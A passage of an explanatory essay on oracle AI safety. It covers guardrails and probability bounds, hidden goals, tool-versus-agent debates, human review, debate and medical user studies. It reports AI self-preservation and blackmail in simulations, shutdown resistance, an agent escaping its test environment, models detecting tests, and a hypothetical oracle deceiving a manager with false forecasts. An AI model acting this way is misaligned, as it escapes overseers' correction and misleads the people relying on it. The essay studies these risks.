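Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates whether releasing it would make a specified harm more likely. People choose the harm, such as severe injury to patients, and the Predictor itself estimates its probability with and without the release. The guardrail then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If the release would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the system gives no answer.

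Suppose α is 0.5 and the harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the system gives no answer. An answer that would double the probability to 2 in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so the system withholds it. An answer that would raise the probability to 1.2 in 1,000 adds only 0.18, so the system releases it.

Small increases can accumulate. If 20 answers each added 0.18 and their effects combined, the probability of harm would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 37 in 1,000, even though every answer passed the check. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. They don't derive A_safe from α, and say that anyone who deploys such a system must establish how the two are related.

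The guardrail also treats silence as the cautious choice. That is reasonable when someone asks about explosives but doubtful when a doctor asks about a patient in intensive care. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need their own analysis. A greater difficulty is that the guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm. If the trained Predictor consistently underestimated a certain harm, the guardrail would let through answers likely to cause it.

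### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answered. They judge the increase by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, not the Predictor's own. They then prove that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

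If we sort a huge number of networks with random settings by how far their answers are from the ideal reasoner's, networks with nearly the same training penalty form a band. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

As a made-up example, suppose that at most one random network in a million is dangerous in any band, and that training could make dangerous networks up to 100 times more common. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most 100 × 0.000001, or 1 in 10,000. If training could make them a million times more common, the bound would be 1, which gives no assurance because every probability is at most 1.

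The proof is short. At any point in training, the Predictor is in some band, and within that band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. The average over all the bands therefore can't exceed that figure either. The strength of this bound depends almost entirely on whether the two factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed in practice.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to the health of 100 users over 100 critical replies each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

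Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number could be wrong by almost any factor, because one mistaken assumption can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that treated lonely users' dependence on a chatbot as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of the Predictors in a band shared that assumption, the dangerous fraction could be close to 1%.

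The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if the settings that make a Predictor accurate also tended to make it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether anything the training program can detect, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which Predictors in a band are dangerous. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

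Two further premises concern the target. The guardrail has to be good enough that even the ideal reasoner's answers would stay within A_safe, and nobody must have chosen the data or starting assumptions to steer the result. These premises and enough computing power allow a simpler argument without C_bad or R_shell. The Predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, and so becomes as safe as the ideal reasoner would be. The bound is meant to cover Predictors that haven't got that far, including every one that people could actually build.

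A small bound also wouldn't mean a small chance of harm in general, because the theorem addresses only the possibility that the Predictor itself ends up working towards a harmful outcome. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest errors that come from too little data or computing power. For example, the Predictor may approve a drug that damages the heart if no record shows the damage, and the theorem doesn't cover that error. They also exclude people who use accurate answers to do harm and agents that others build around the Predictor. They leave interactions between several Predictors to future work.

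### Goals that arise inside a predictor

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. Such a model would run its own search, and the goal of that search might differ from the criterion its developers used to train it. The model could end up with that goal without anyone rewarding it for having it, as long as it scored well in training.

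Yudkowsky used evolution as a precedent for a system developing goals of its own. Natural selection shaped people only by how well they replicated, yet they developed their own drives and transformed much of the Earth's surface. The comparison is less worrying for LawZero's design than for most others, because evolution favoured organisms for their effects on their surroundings, and consequence-invariant training is supposed to avoid selecting a system for its effects.

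But a predictor might contain goal-directed processes for another reason. To predict what a chess player or a fraudster will do next, a network needs some representation of how they plan, so training for accuracy could lead it to develop machinery for planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that representing a malicious agent is different from being one, just as a detective can anticipate a thief's next move without becoming a thief. If the evidence suggested a malicious agent was at work, an honest Predictor would raise its estimates of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

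They also reply that the source of dangerous behaviour doesn't affect the bound. A Predictor with a hidden goal still has to underestimate harm repeatedly and consistently, so it already counts towards the dangerous fraction. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. This helps less than it may seem, because a network could follow the same policy every time without remembering having done so before.

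The counting argument is weakest here. Ten thousand independent mistakes are extremely unlikely, but a single hidden goal could produce all of them and make them fit together. The argument therefore depends on how often training would produce a network with such a goal, which neither side has measured. It might almost never happen if nothing in training favours it. But if an all-purpose planner with some goal turned out to be a compact way of predicting the world, training for accuracy alone might favour it, and C_bad would be large.

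Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer's statements to expose some hidden goals. Training penalises the Predictor if the probabilities it gives those statements are inconsistent with each other, so a plausible story that doesn't support its conclusion should lead to a penalty. A goal that never appears in the statements could still go undetected.

### Experiments with language models

Recent experiments have found behaviour in language models that looks goal-directed. Among those Bengio and colleagues cite, *Agentic misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 4 used blackmail and tried to preserve itself in simulated situations. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that some leading models resisted shutdown when they had an unfinished task.

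Both experiments gave the models tasks and ways of acting on their environment, and the models' training had gone far beyond text prediction. The results are good evidence that current methods can produce systems that act to keep themselves running in certain situations, but much weaker evidence about a system that only returns probabilities and was never rewarded for completing a task.

*Emergent misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an oracle's situation because the harmful behaviour appeared in answers to questions. After further training on the narrow task of writing insecure code, models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This training had the models imitate examples and did not reward them for anything their answers caused. Removing rewards for consequences is therefore not enough to keep a language model's answers harmless.

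A simple explanation is that the models predict text, and the training made them imitate a more malicious sort of author. Fornasiere and colleagues think a model of human text is not goal-directed in itself, but that further training or a scaffold can easily make it so. LawZero records text as something that a particular person said, which is meant to stop the Predictor from adopting authors' aims. If imitation is the right explanation, the result supports LawZero's decision to change the data as well as the training signal.

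To behave well only while people were checking it, a system with a hidden goal would have to recognise when they were. Other experiments have examined related abilities. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied models that can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Fornasiere and several LawZero colleagues (2026) found that language models can recognise when someone adds random noise to their internal activity or applies dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Bengio and colleagues mention this as a possible sign that models could detect training itself. A model's ability to recognise tests makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model has a hidden goal.

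None of these experiments tested a Predictor trained by LawZero's method. The Predictor is supposed to start from random settings, so adapting an existing language model wouldn't reproduce the design. Bengio and colleagues still suggest training such a model further with their objective and kind of data, then comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. An improvement would be encouraging, but the adapted model might keep goals from its earlier training, and those goals, rather than LawZero's method, could cause a failure.

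## What does a person between the answer and the action add?

A dose recommended by an oracle can harm a patient only if someone gives it, whether or not the oracle has goals. People disagree about how much safety that provides. Some see the nurse who gives the dose as only a channel through which the system acts. Others point out that the people around an oracle choose what to ask, supply facts it lacks, work out what the answer means for their case and can refuse to follow it.

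### Summarise or execute

The best-known argument for the second view is Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. As reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, it compares two programs, an agent and a tool, that both use a fixed body of data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well.

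Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose the second version, because a program that scores options can also show the scores. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its best candidate answers with their scores. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and people could automate the kinds of collection that had proved safe. He thought such a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, unlike an oracle that has its own goals and has to be confined.

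Yudkowsky replied that "show the plan, don't carry it out" is easy to say in English but hard to program. A chess computer may base its move on a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no player could read. If an oracle outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm this by studying the sequence. The program therefore needs some criterion for selecting what to tell people.

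He repeated a commenter's example of how the criterion could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system replies that he will soon die of it and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. In despair, the patient kills himself, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate.

A contributor to the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* thought this example still described an agent. In his view, a tool would choose an answer separately from choosing how to present it. For example, it could score each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, instead of scoring each message by what would happen once someone read it. A plan that works well but sounds appalling would then keep its high score, so the scoring would not favour plans with hidden drawbacks. He admitted that the more precisely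 he defined a tool, the less sure he was that most powerful AIs would be tools.

A reader can miss what matters even when the system hides nothing on purpose. Bostrom suggested that a genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace pointed out that such a preview has to fit a large and complicated future into a short conversation, so the system must choose what to mention. The preview helps if the system has identified a feature of the plan but can't tell whether people would object to it. If the system is wrong about what people value and has no indication of the error, it may leave out the detail that would have made them refuse.

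*From Superintelligence*, an unsigned set of notes on Bostrom's book, says an oracle has an advantage over a genie because it needs less understanding of what people intend, since people turn its answers into actions themselves. But according to the notes, both oracles and genies offer only limited protection against a foolish operator.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he had thought a lot about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely. It may be easier to ask what would change without the human.

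### Replacing the person with a rule

We can test what a person adds between the answer and the action by replacing her with a rule that always follows the answer. Any change in outcomes is her contribution, which may be good or bad. If outcomes stay the same, she was adding nothing, and a machine could have done her part.

Suppose an oracle recommends treatments for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. The rule then gets 90 right. A doctor gets

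90 + c − r

right, where c is the number of wrong recommendations she replaces with right ones and r is the number of right ones she replaces with wrong ones. If c is 7 and r is 5, she gets 92 right. Another doctor who also overrules the system 12 times, but with c at 3 and r at 9, gets only 84 right. A third follows every recommendation and gets 90. Only experiments can show which of them is typical.

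The test is whether the person changes what happens. A reader who always follows a chatbot's recommendations does not, even if readers supply all the meaning of its sentences, as Searle's argument implies.

How much a person adds depends on the setting. A driver who follows a navigation app makes almost no difference on most trips, but she does when she sees that a bridge is closed. A nurse makes a difference if a patient tells her about an allergy that isn't in his file. In these cases, the driver and the nurse have information that the system lacks, so they aren't limited by its data.

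A technician who makes a protein from a DNA sequence printed by an oracle AI can refuse to make it, but she can't tell a cure from a poison by reading the sequence. Replacing her with a laboratory robot would therefore change little. Automating the job of an analyst who has to approve 600 alerts an hour would also change little, because six seconds per alert is rarely long enough to find out anything that isn't in the alert.

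The rule "follow the answer" can't be applied to some answers by itself. If an oracle forecasts that a patient has a 40% chance of surviving six months with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it, someone has to add another rule before acting, such as "treat whenever treatment improves survival". Under that rule, a patient who would rather avoid the side effects would still be treated, so outcomes change when she no longer decides. She contributes her preferences, and would still do so if the forecasts were perfect.

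A person may also make a difference only rarely. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and ground radar showed nothing. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had called the warning real. On almost every other night, replacing him with a rule would have made no difference, so a short test of the rule would probably have made him seem unnecessary.

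Hospitals could apply the test without letting a machine treat anyone. They would only need to study cases where the doctor overrules the system, because in all other cases she does the same thing as a rule that always follows its recommendation. But the hospital sees only what happened after she overruled the system, not what would have happened if she had followed it. To compare the two, it would need to choose at random between the doctor's decision and the system's recommendation in some of the disputed cases, or ask independent experts to review them.

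### When the answer takes the reader into account

So far the answers have been the same no matter who acts on them. An oracle that chooses its answers for their effects might give different answers to different readers.

Suppose such an oracle has acquired the goal of closing 30 hospital beds. If a scaffold carries out its instructions, the oracle can print "close 30 beds". A manager would refuse that instruction, but the oracle can print a false forecast that few patients will arrive next month, which leads her to close the beds herself. She thought about the decision, but the outcome is the same. This is the strongest case for calling a person a channel. It applies only when an oracle has a goal and can predict the person well, so it doesn't describe every system that answers questions.

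Good intentions don't protect the person using an oracle's answers from manipulation. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, quote a warning from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that an advanced oracle could offer an altruist a world without poverty or disease. The precautions they list include resetting the oracle after each question, which would stop it from gradually manipulating the same person over many conversations but wouldn't prevent a single misleading forecast.

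In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky also asked who considers the consequences of an answer. If the oracle doesn't, its users have to foresee the effects of inventions that no human could have produced. He wasn't confident that they could, and users who can't are a poor safeguard even when nobody is deceiving them.

But the rule replaces only what a person does after the answer, and someone also chose the question. A hospital that asks which patients cost the most will get a different list from one that asks which patients would benefit most from a home visit. If staff follow either list automatically, they add nothing at that stage, but the choice of question has already determined who gets help. An oracle with a hidden goal can influence the next question only through its earlier answers, which is a good reason not to ask it to suggest questions.

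### Responsibility without a difference

Suppose a nurse sees that a printed dose is ten times the usual one and gives it anyway. She doesn't know that a dispensing machine would have given the same dose if she had refused. Replacing her with a rule to always give the printed dose would not have changed what the patient received, but she is still to blame for giving it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of case famous in 1969. In his example, a man decides to do something, unaware that someone else was ready to force him if he had decided otherwise. He couldn't have avoided doing it, but most people hold him responsible because nobody interfered. Philosophers still argue about whether the example works, but it suggests that responsibility depends on how someone came to act, not only on whether the result would have been different.

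A person can also make a difference without being at fault. A nurse who misreads a dose because the screen is faulty affects the patient, but she may not be to blame.

Responsibility also depends on what someone had a fair chance to notice. If managers give an analyst six seconds per alert, they bear much of the responsibility for an alert she misses. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the analyst's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails.

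A named person in charge can be worth keeping even when she changes few outcomes. Patients can ask her for an explanation, a court can question her, and she has a reason to demand better equipment because she may be blamed if something goes wrong. But these benefits don't include catching errors, so a hospital that gets only these shouldn't tell its patients that a doctor checks every answer.

### Knowing something you can't check

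A reader who can't check an answer might still learn something from it, depending partly on what knowledge requires. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a child can know it is cold outside by reading a thermometer, without knowing how thermometers work or how often they fail.

In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he possesses it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, and he is right. BonJour argued that the belief is irrational, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch. He concluded that reliability isn't enough and that Norman also needs a reason to trust his belief.

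Suppose a woman finds an unlabelled terminal in a hospital corridor, asks whether a drug is safe and believes the reply. The system happens to be an excellent oracle, but she is much like Norman, because she has no good reason to trust it. A doctor who has compared the same system's answers with test results for a year has a good reason to believe the same reply.

A reliabilist can also distinguish between the visitor and the doctor. The visitor trusts an unknown screen, and people who do that are often wrong, while the doctor trusts a system she has tested. Since the same oracle produced both answers, the disagreement is then about which description of the process matters. Anyone deciding whether to take the drug needs to know how reliable the system is on questions of this kind, whichever theory they accept.

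A record of past answers may not show whether an oracle will be reliable on questions people can't check. Suppose an oracle has answered 1,000 checkable questions and got 990 right. It might be reporting what is true, or it might be a human simulator, predicting what a well-informed person would conclude. Assume that both kinds would get 99% of checkable questions right, but that on questions no one can check, the first would still get 99% right and the second only 60%.

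If the reader starts by thinking the two equally likely, the record doesn't help her choose, because both predict it equally well. She should expect

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795,

or about 80% accuracy on the uncheckable questions. Another million checks of the same kind would leave this figure where it is.

More expensive checks can help. The hospital could pick 300 questions at random from those it would normally never check and pay for the investigations needed to settle them. If all 300 answers were right, it could be fairly confident that the error rate on such questions was below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would answer 300 questions without a mistake only about 5% of the time. But this works only for questions that an investigation could settle, and it assumes that the system doesn't answer differently when someone is going to check.

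For the rest, a reader needs a reason that doesn't come from the record, such as an understanding of how the system works. LawZero tries to provide one with its argument about training.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand. Anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, even if it came from a known liar. Bostrom thought an untrustworthy oracle might still be useful for questions like this.

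Mathematical proofs are the most important example. Sarma and Hay compare two kinds of mathematical software. A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica, calculates answers to specific problems, often ones far beyond what anyone could solve on paper. An interactive theorem prover builds a proof from fixed axioms so that the software can verify each step. Writing a proof this way is often harder than doing the mathematics normally, so people have mostly used theorem provers for critical software and computer hardware, where mistakes are very expensive.

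An algebra program that doesn't check the sign of x may simplify √(x²) to x. This is right when x is 3 but wrong when x is −3, because √((−3)²) = √9 = 3. A theorem prover rejects the step unless it has a proof that x isn't negative.

Sarma and Hay treat computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics. A flaw in such a system may do little harm when people use it only for that purpose, but Sarma and Hay worry that a more general AI could exploit such flaws to give people misleading answers that are hard to verify. They therefore want researchers to combine algebra systems with theorem provers, which in the best case would confirm the answers that the algebra systems quickly produce.

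AI companies now do something similar with language models. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. But for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released that August, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a theorem prover.

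Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Quartz (2026) reported that the published files contained no "sorry", so the software had checked every step. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. That number would help people judge how good the model is, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are valid, because a proof that passes the checker is just as good if the model usually fails.

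A model could also produce more arguments than anyone formalises. Suppose a company publishes 100 manuscripts and Lean has checked the proofs in 60 of them. For the other 40, readers again need either an expert or a reason to trust the model. Unless somebody chose the 60 at random, they are only limited evidence about the rest, because the arguments that are easiest to formalise may also be the least likely to contain a mistake.

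A person still has work to do after a proof checker accepts a proof. *AI for Mathematics* uses the term "semantic review" for checking that a formal statement captures the intended mathematics. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the ordinary counting numbers gives 0, because those numbers don't include negatives. A theorem about differences could therefore be correctly proved and still not mean what a reader would assume. The person has to check only a few definitions and a statement instead of perhaps hundreds of pages, but the proof checker can't do that part for her.

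Arbital describes an oracle that relies on such checking alone. It would search for proofs in standard set theory, and a separate program would check each one. The operators would learn only that a statement they had chosen was proved. They would never see the proof, which might contain a message meant to manipulate them. This leaves the oracle with very little influence, but it is hard to think of a provable statement that would solve an urgent practical problem.

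A theorem prover could confirm that a drug's dose follows from a certain model of the kidneys, but not that the model is right about the patient. Most medical questions depend on facts of that kind, so a reader can't just trust a small program instead of the oracle.

### Two models and a judge

Another approach is to have a second system look for mistakes in the first one's answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each is rewarded only if the judge chooses its answer. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

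Suppose a patient's file runs to 3,000 pages and the judge has time to read two of them. One system claims the patient has never had a reaction to penicillin. The other quotes a line from page 1,412 that records a reaction. The judge can settle the question by checking that line, without reading the rest.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could see and quote from. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76% and 48%. The debaters' access to the story makes this benefit easy to explain. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks the same year. On tasks where the debaters had no extra information, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

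Later work moved closer to the situations where people would need help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about covid-19 more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after a single adviser made its case. Researchers could already check these claims, so the result doesn't show how debate would work on a question nobody can settle.

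A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one in time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by having one system break the claim into parts and the other assign a probability to each part. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. Some real arguments will meet this condition, but it isn't clear how many.

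Debate gives a judge more information, and so a better chance of passing the replacement test. But the judge doesn't have to be human. If a weaker model can decide which debater is right, a company may see no need to pay a person to do it.

### Scaffolds in place of people

A company that replaces its human readers with a scaffold is carrying out the replacement test in practice, and it has strong reasons to do so. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, a model needs two seconds for each, and a person needs five minutes to review one. The model alone can finish in about seven minutes. Having a person review every step increases the total to nearly 17 hours. Reviewing only the final result keeps it to about 12 minutes, but by then any harmful step has already happened.

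Grace similarly argued that a daily human check might be a small burden, but that requiring people to understand every internal decision could make a system too slow to compete. She added that a shortage of people to check the systems could also limit how many anyone could run.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool because nearly all software already did. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs that show them things and overlook the rest. Computers move data around in memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input. Whether a program waits for a person's advice depends on whether the advice is worth the delay.

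*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that tools will be less intelligent than agents. Choosing which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem is a kind of action, so a system that learns to make these choices well should learn faster than one that waits for instructions. We can't tell from current AI agents how large this advantage is, because they are trained on a great deal of fixed text and then trained further with rewards for completing tasks.

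A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources, which include the AI. If a hospital asks how to shorten its waiting lists, the most efficient plan may be to let the system run the appointments. The system could recommend this without wanting power, as long as the plan really would score best. A manager could reject the suggestion, whereas a scaffold that always followed the answer would hand over the appointments immediately.

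*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, and that companies want agents because their users want them. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Like the blackmail and shutdown experiments, that incident is better evidence about agents than about oracles.

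Some people argued that a race for power would lead someone to build an agent anyway. Karnofsky replied that a programmer reckless enough to release one for that reason would probably ignore any theory of how to make it safe, so the remedy would be to stop the programmer rather than give up on tools. This is a fair reply about a lone programmer, but it is less convincing about thousands of ordinary businesses that each save a little time by removing one more approval.

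When code replaces the person, how far the system is still an oracle depends on that code, called the scaffold. The simplest scaffold asks the model for the best next action, carries it out and repeats. The model still only answers questions, but the whole system is an agent. Someone reading the code could predict almost nothing about what the system will do, because the model's answers determine every action.

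Bengio and colleagues propose a scaffold in which the Predictor checks each action for harm. People would no longer read each answer, but they would decide beforehand which harms to look for and how much risk to accept. The design can't stop someone else from putting the same Predictor inside the simplest loop.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the assumption that very capable AI must be a single goal-directed agent. He described a collection of services that each do a particular job. In a hospital, one might forecast recoveries, another suggest doses and a third check for dangerous combinations of drugs. A person could step in at many points in such an arrangement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay a person to do so.

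Rules written in advance are also limited to the information their authors thought to include, while the nurse can use other information. If a patient mentions an allergy on the way to the treatment room, a scaffold with no input for what patients say will give him the drug unless the nurse can stop it.

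## What do experiments find when people use a system's answers?

The nurse who hears about an allergy and improves on the system's answer is an invented example. To find out how often real people improve on a system's answers, researchers measure how well people do alone, how well the system does alone, and how well people do when they use the system. Comparing the last two results amounts to the replacement test.

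### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems. They asked participants which of five courses of action they would take, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had in mind. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

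The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Nobody answered more than two scenarios, and each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time.

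The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing what to do, and significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group would have. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

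### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show how the success rate fell from 95% to about a third. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. So on average, about 26 percentage points were lost before participants had a useful suggestion to accept or reject, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

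Some of the early loss occurred because people gave the chatbot incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

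The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss came from choosing among a chatbot's suggestions. A chatbot mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from its suggestions at random. One participant's reason was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

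Part of the gap between the models and their users comes from the experiment's scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition and so favoured longer lists. The models working alone also had a description written by doctors who knew which details mattered. Their 95% success rate is therefore a very high standard for a chatbot that relies on what a patient types. But these points don't obviously explain why people with a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than people with a search engine.

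Bean and colleagues also ran a version of the replacement test, with language models playing the patients. Using the same three chatbots, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. A hospital can't replace its patients with models, because only the patients know what they are feeling.

Simulated patients and exam questions were also poor predictors of what real people would do. Simulated patients and real people named a relevant condition most often in different scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave a correct answer.

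The participants took part between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical exams but were unsure whether people using them would also do better. Even when tested without a user, newer models don't always give better advice. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 ChatGPT models on when people should seek care and found no overall improvement in the newer ones.

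*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if the description mentioned friends or family who played down the symptoms, usually to less urgent care. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same kind of influence when the user is a doctor. The tests of ChatGPT's advice didn't involve real patients, so they can't show whether people now benefit more from using a chatbot than they did in 2024.

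### Doctors who can see the sources

Early results with doctors were disappointing, even though doctors should be better than the public at judging medical advice. Bean and colleagues cite one experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help.

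Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments on people and AI, in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI systems in these experiments are now outdated, but a more recent study of doctors fits the same pattern.

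*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 doctors improving and one getting worse.

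CORA alone would have done better still. The published counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while the doctors ended up right in 608. The doctors were right in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 where it was right. So they improved on the system in some cases but made it worse in about twice as many:

644 + 31 − 67 = 608.

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice, and under-reliance when they reject right advice. The doctors did both. When they started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one, they switched to it 64.3% of the time. When they started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own 64.6% of the time.

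The cited passages seem to have made a large difference. The table shows how often doctors made the right choice when CORA disagreed with them and one of the two was right.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Accepted CORA's right answer | Rejected CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

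A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation at all, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable. This is a plausible reading of the table, but the figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. Perhaps doctors who were already unsure of their own answers were also more willing to see support for CORA's.

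The rise in accuracy has a similar weakness. Every doctor answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question twice. The test also included only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, and it did so for fewer than half of the larger set they came from.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of second thoughts. Half of the 68 students could use a language model, and they put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the other half. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model diagnosed it correctly, and none of the others did.

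This large benefit shows that the results with chest X-rays and with the public aren't typical of every task. A system seems likely to help most when its users know little about the disease and are given a well-written case to copy into it. But comparing students with and without a model can't show whether the students added anything to the model's answer.

### Beginners in a laboratory

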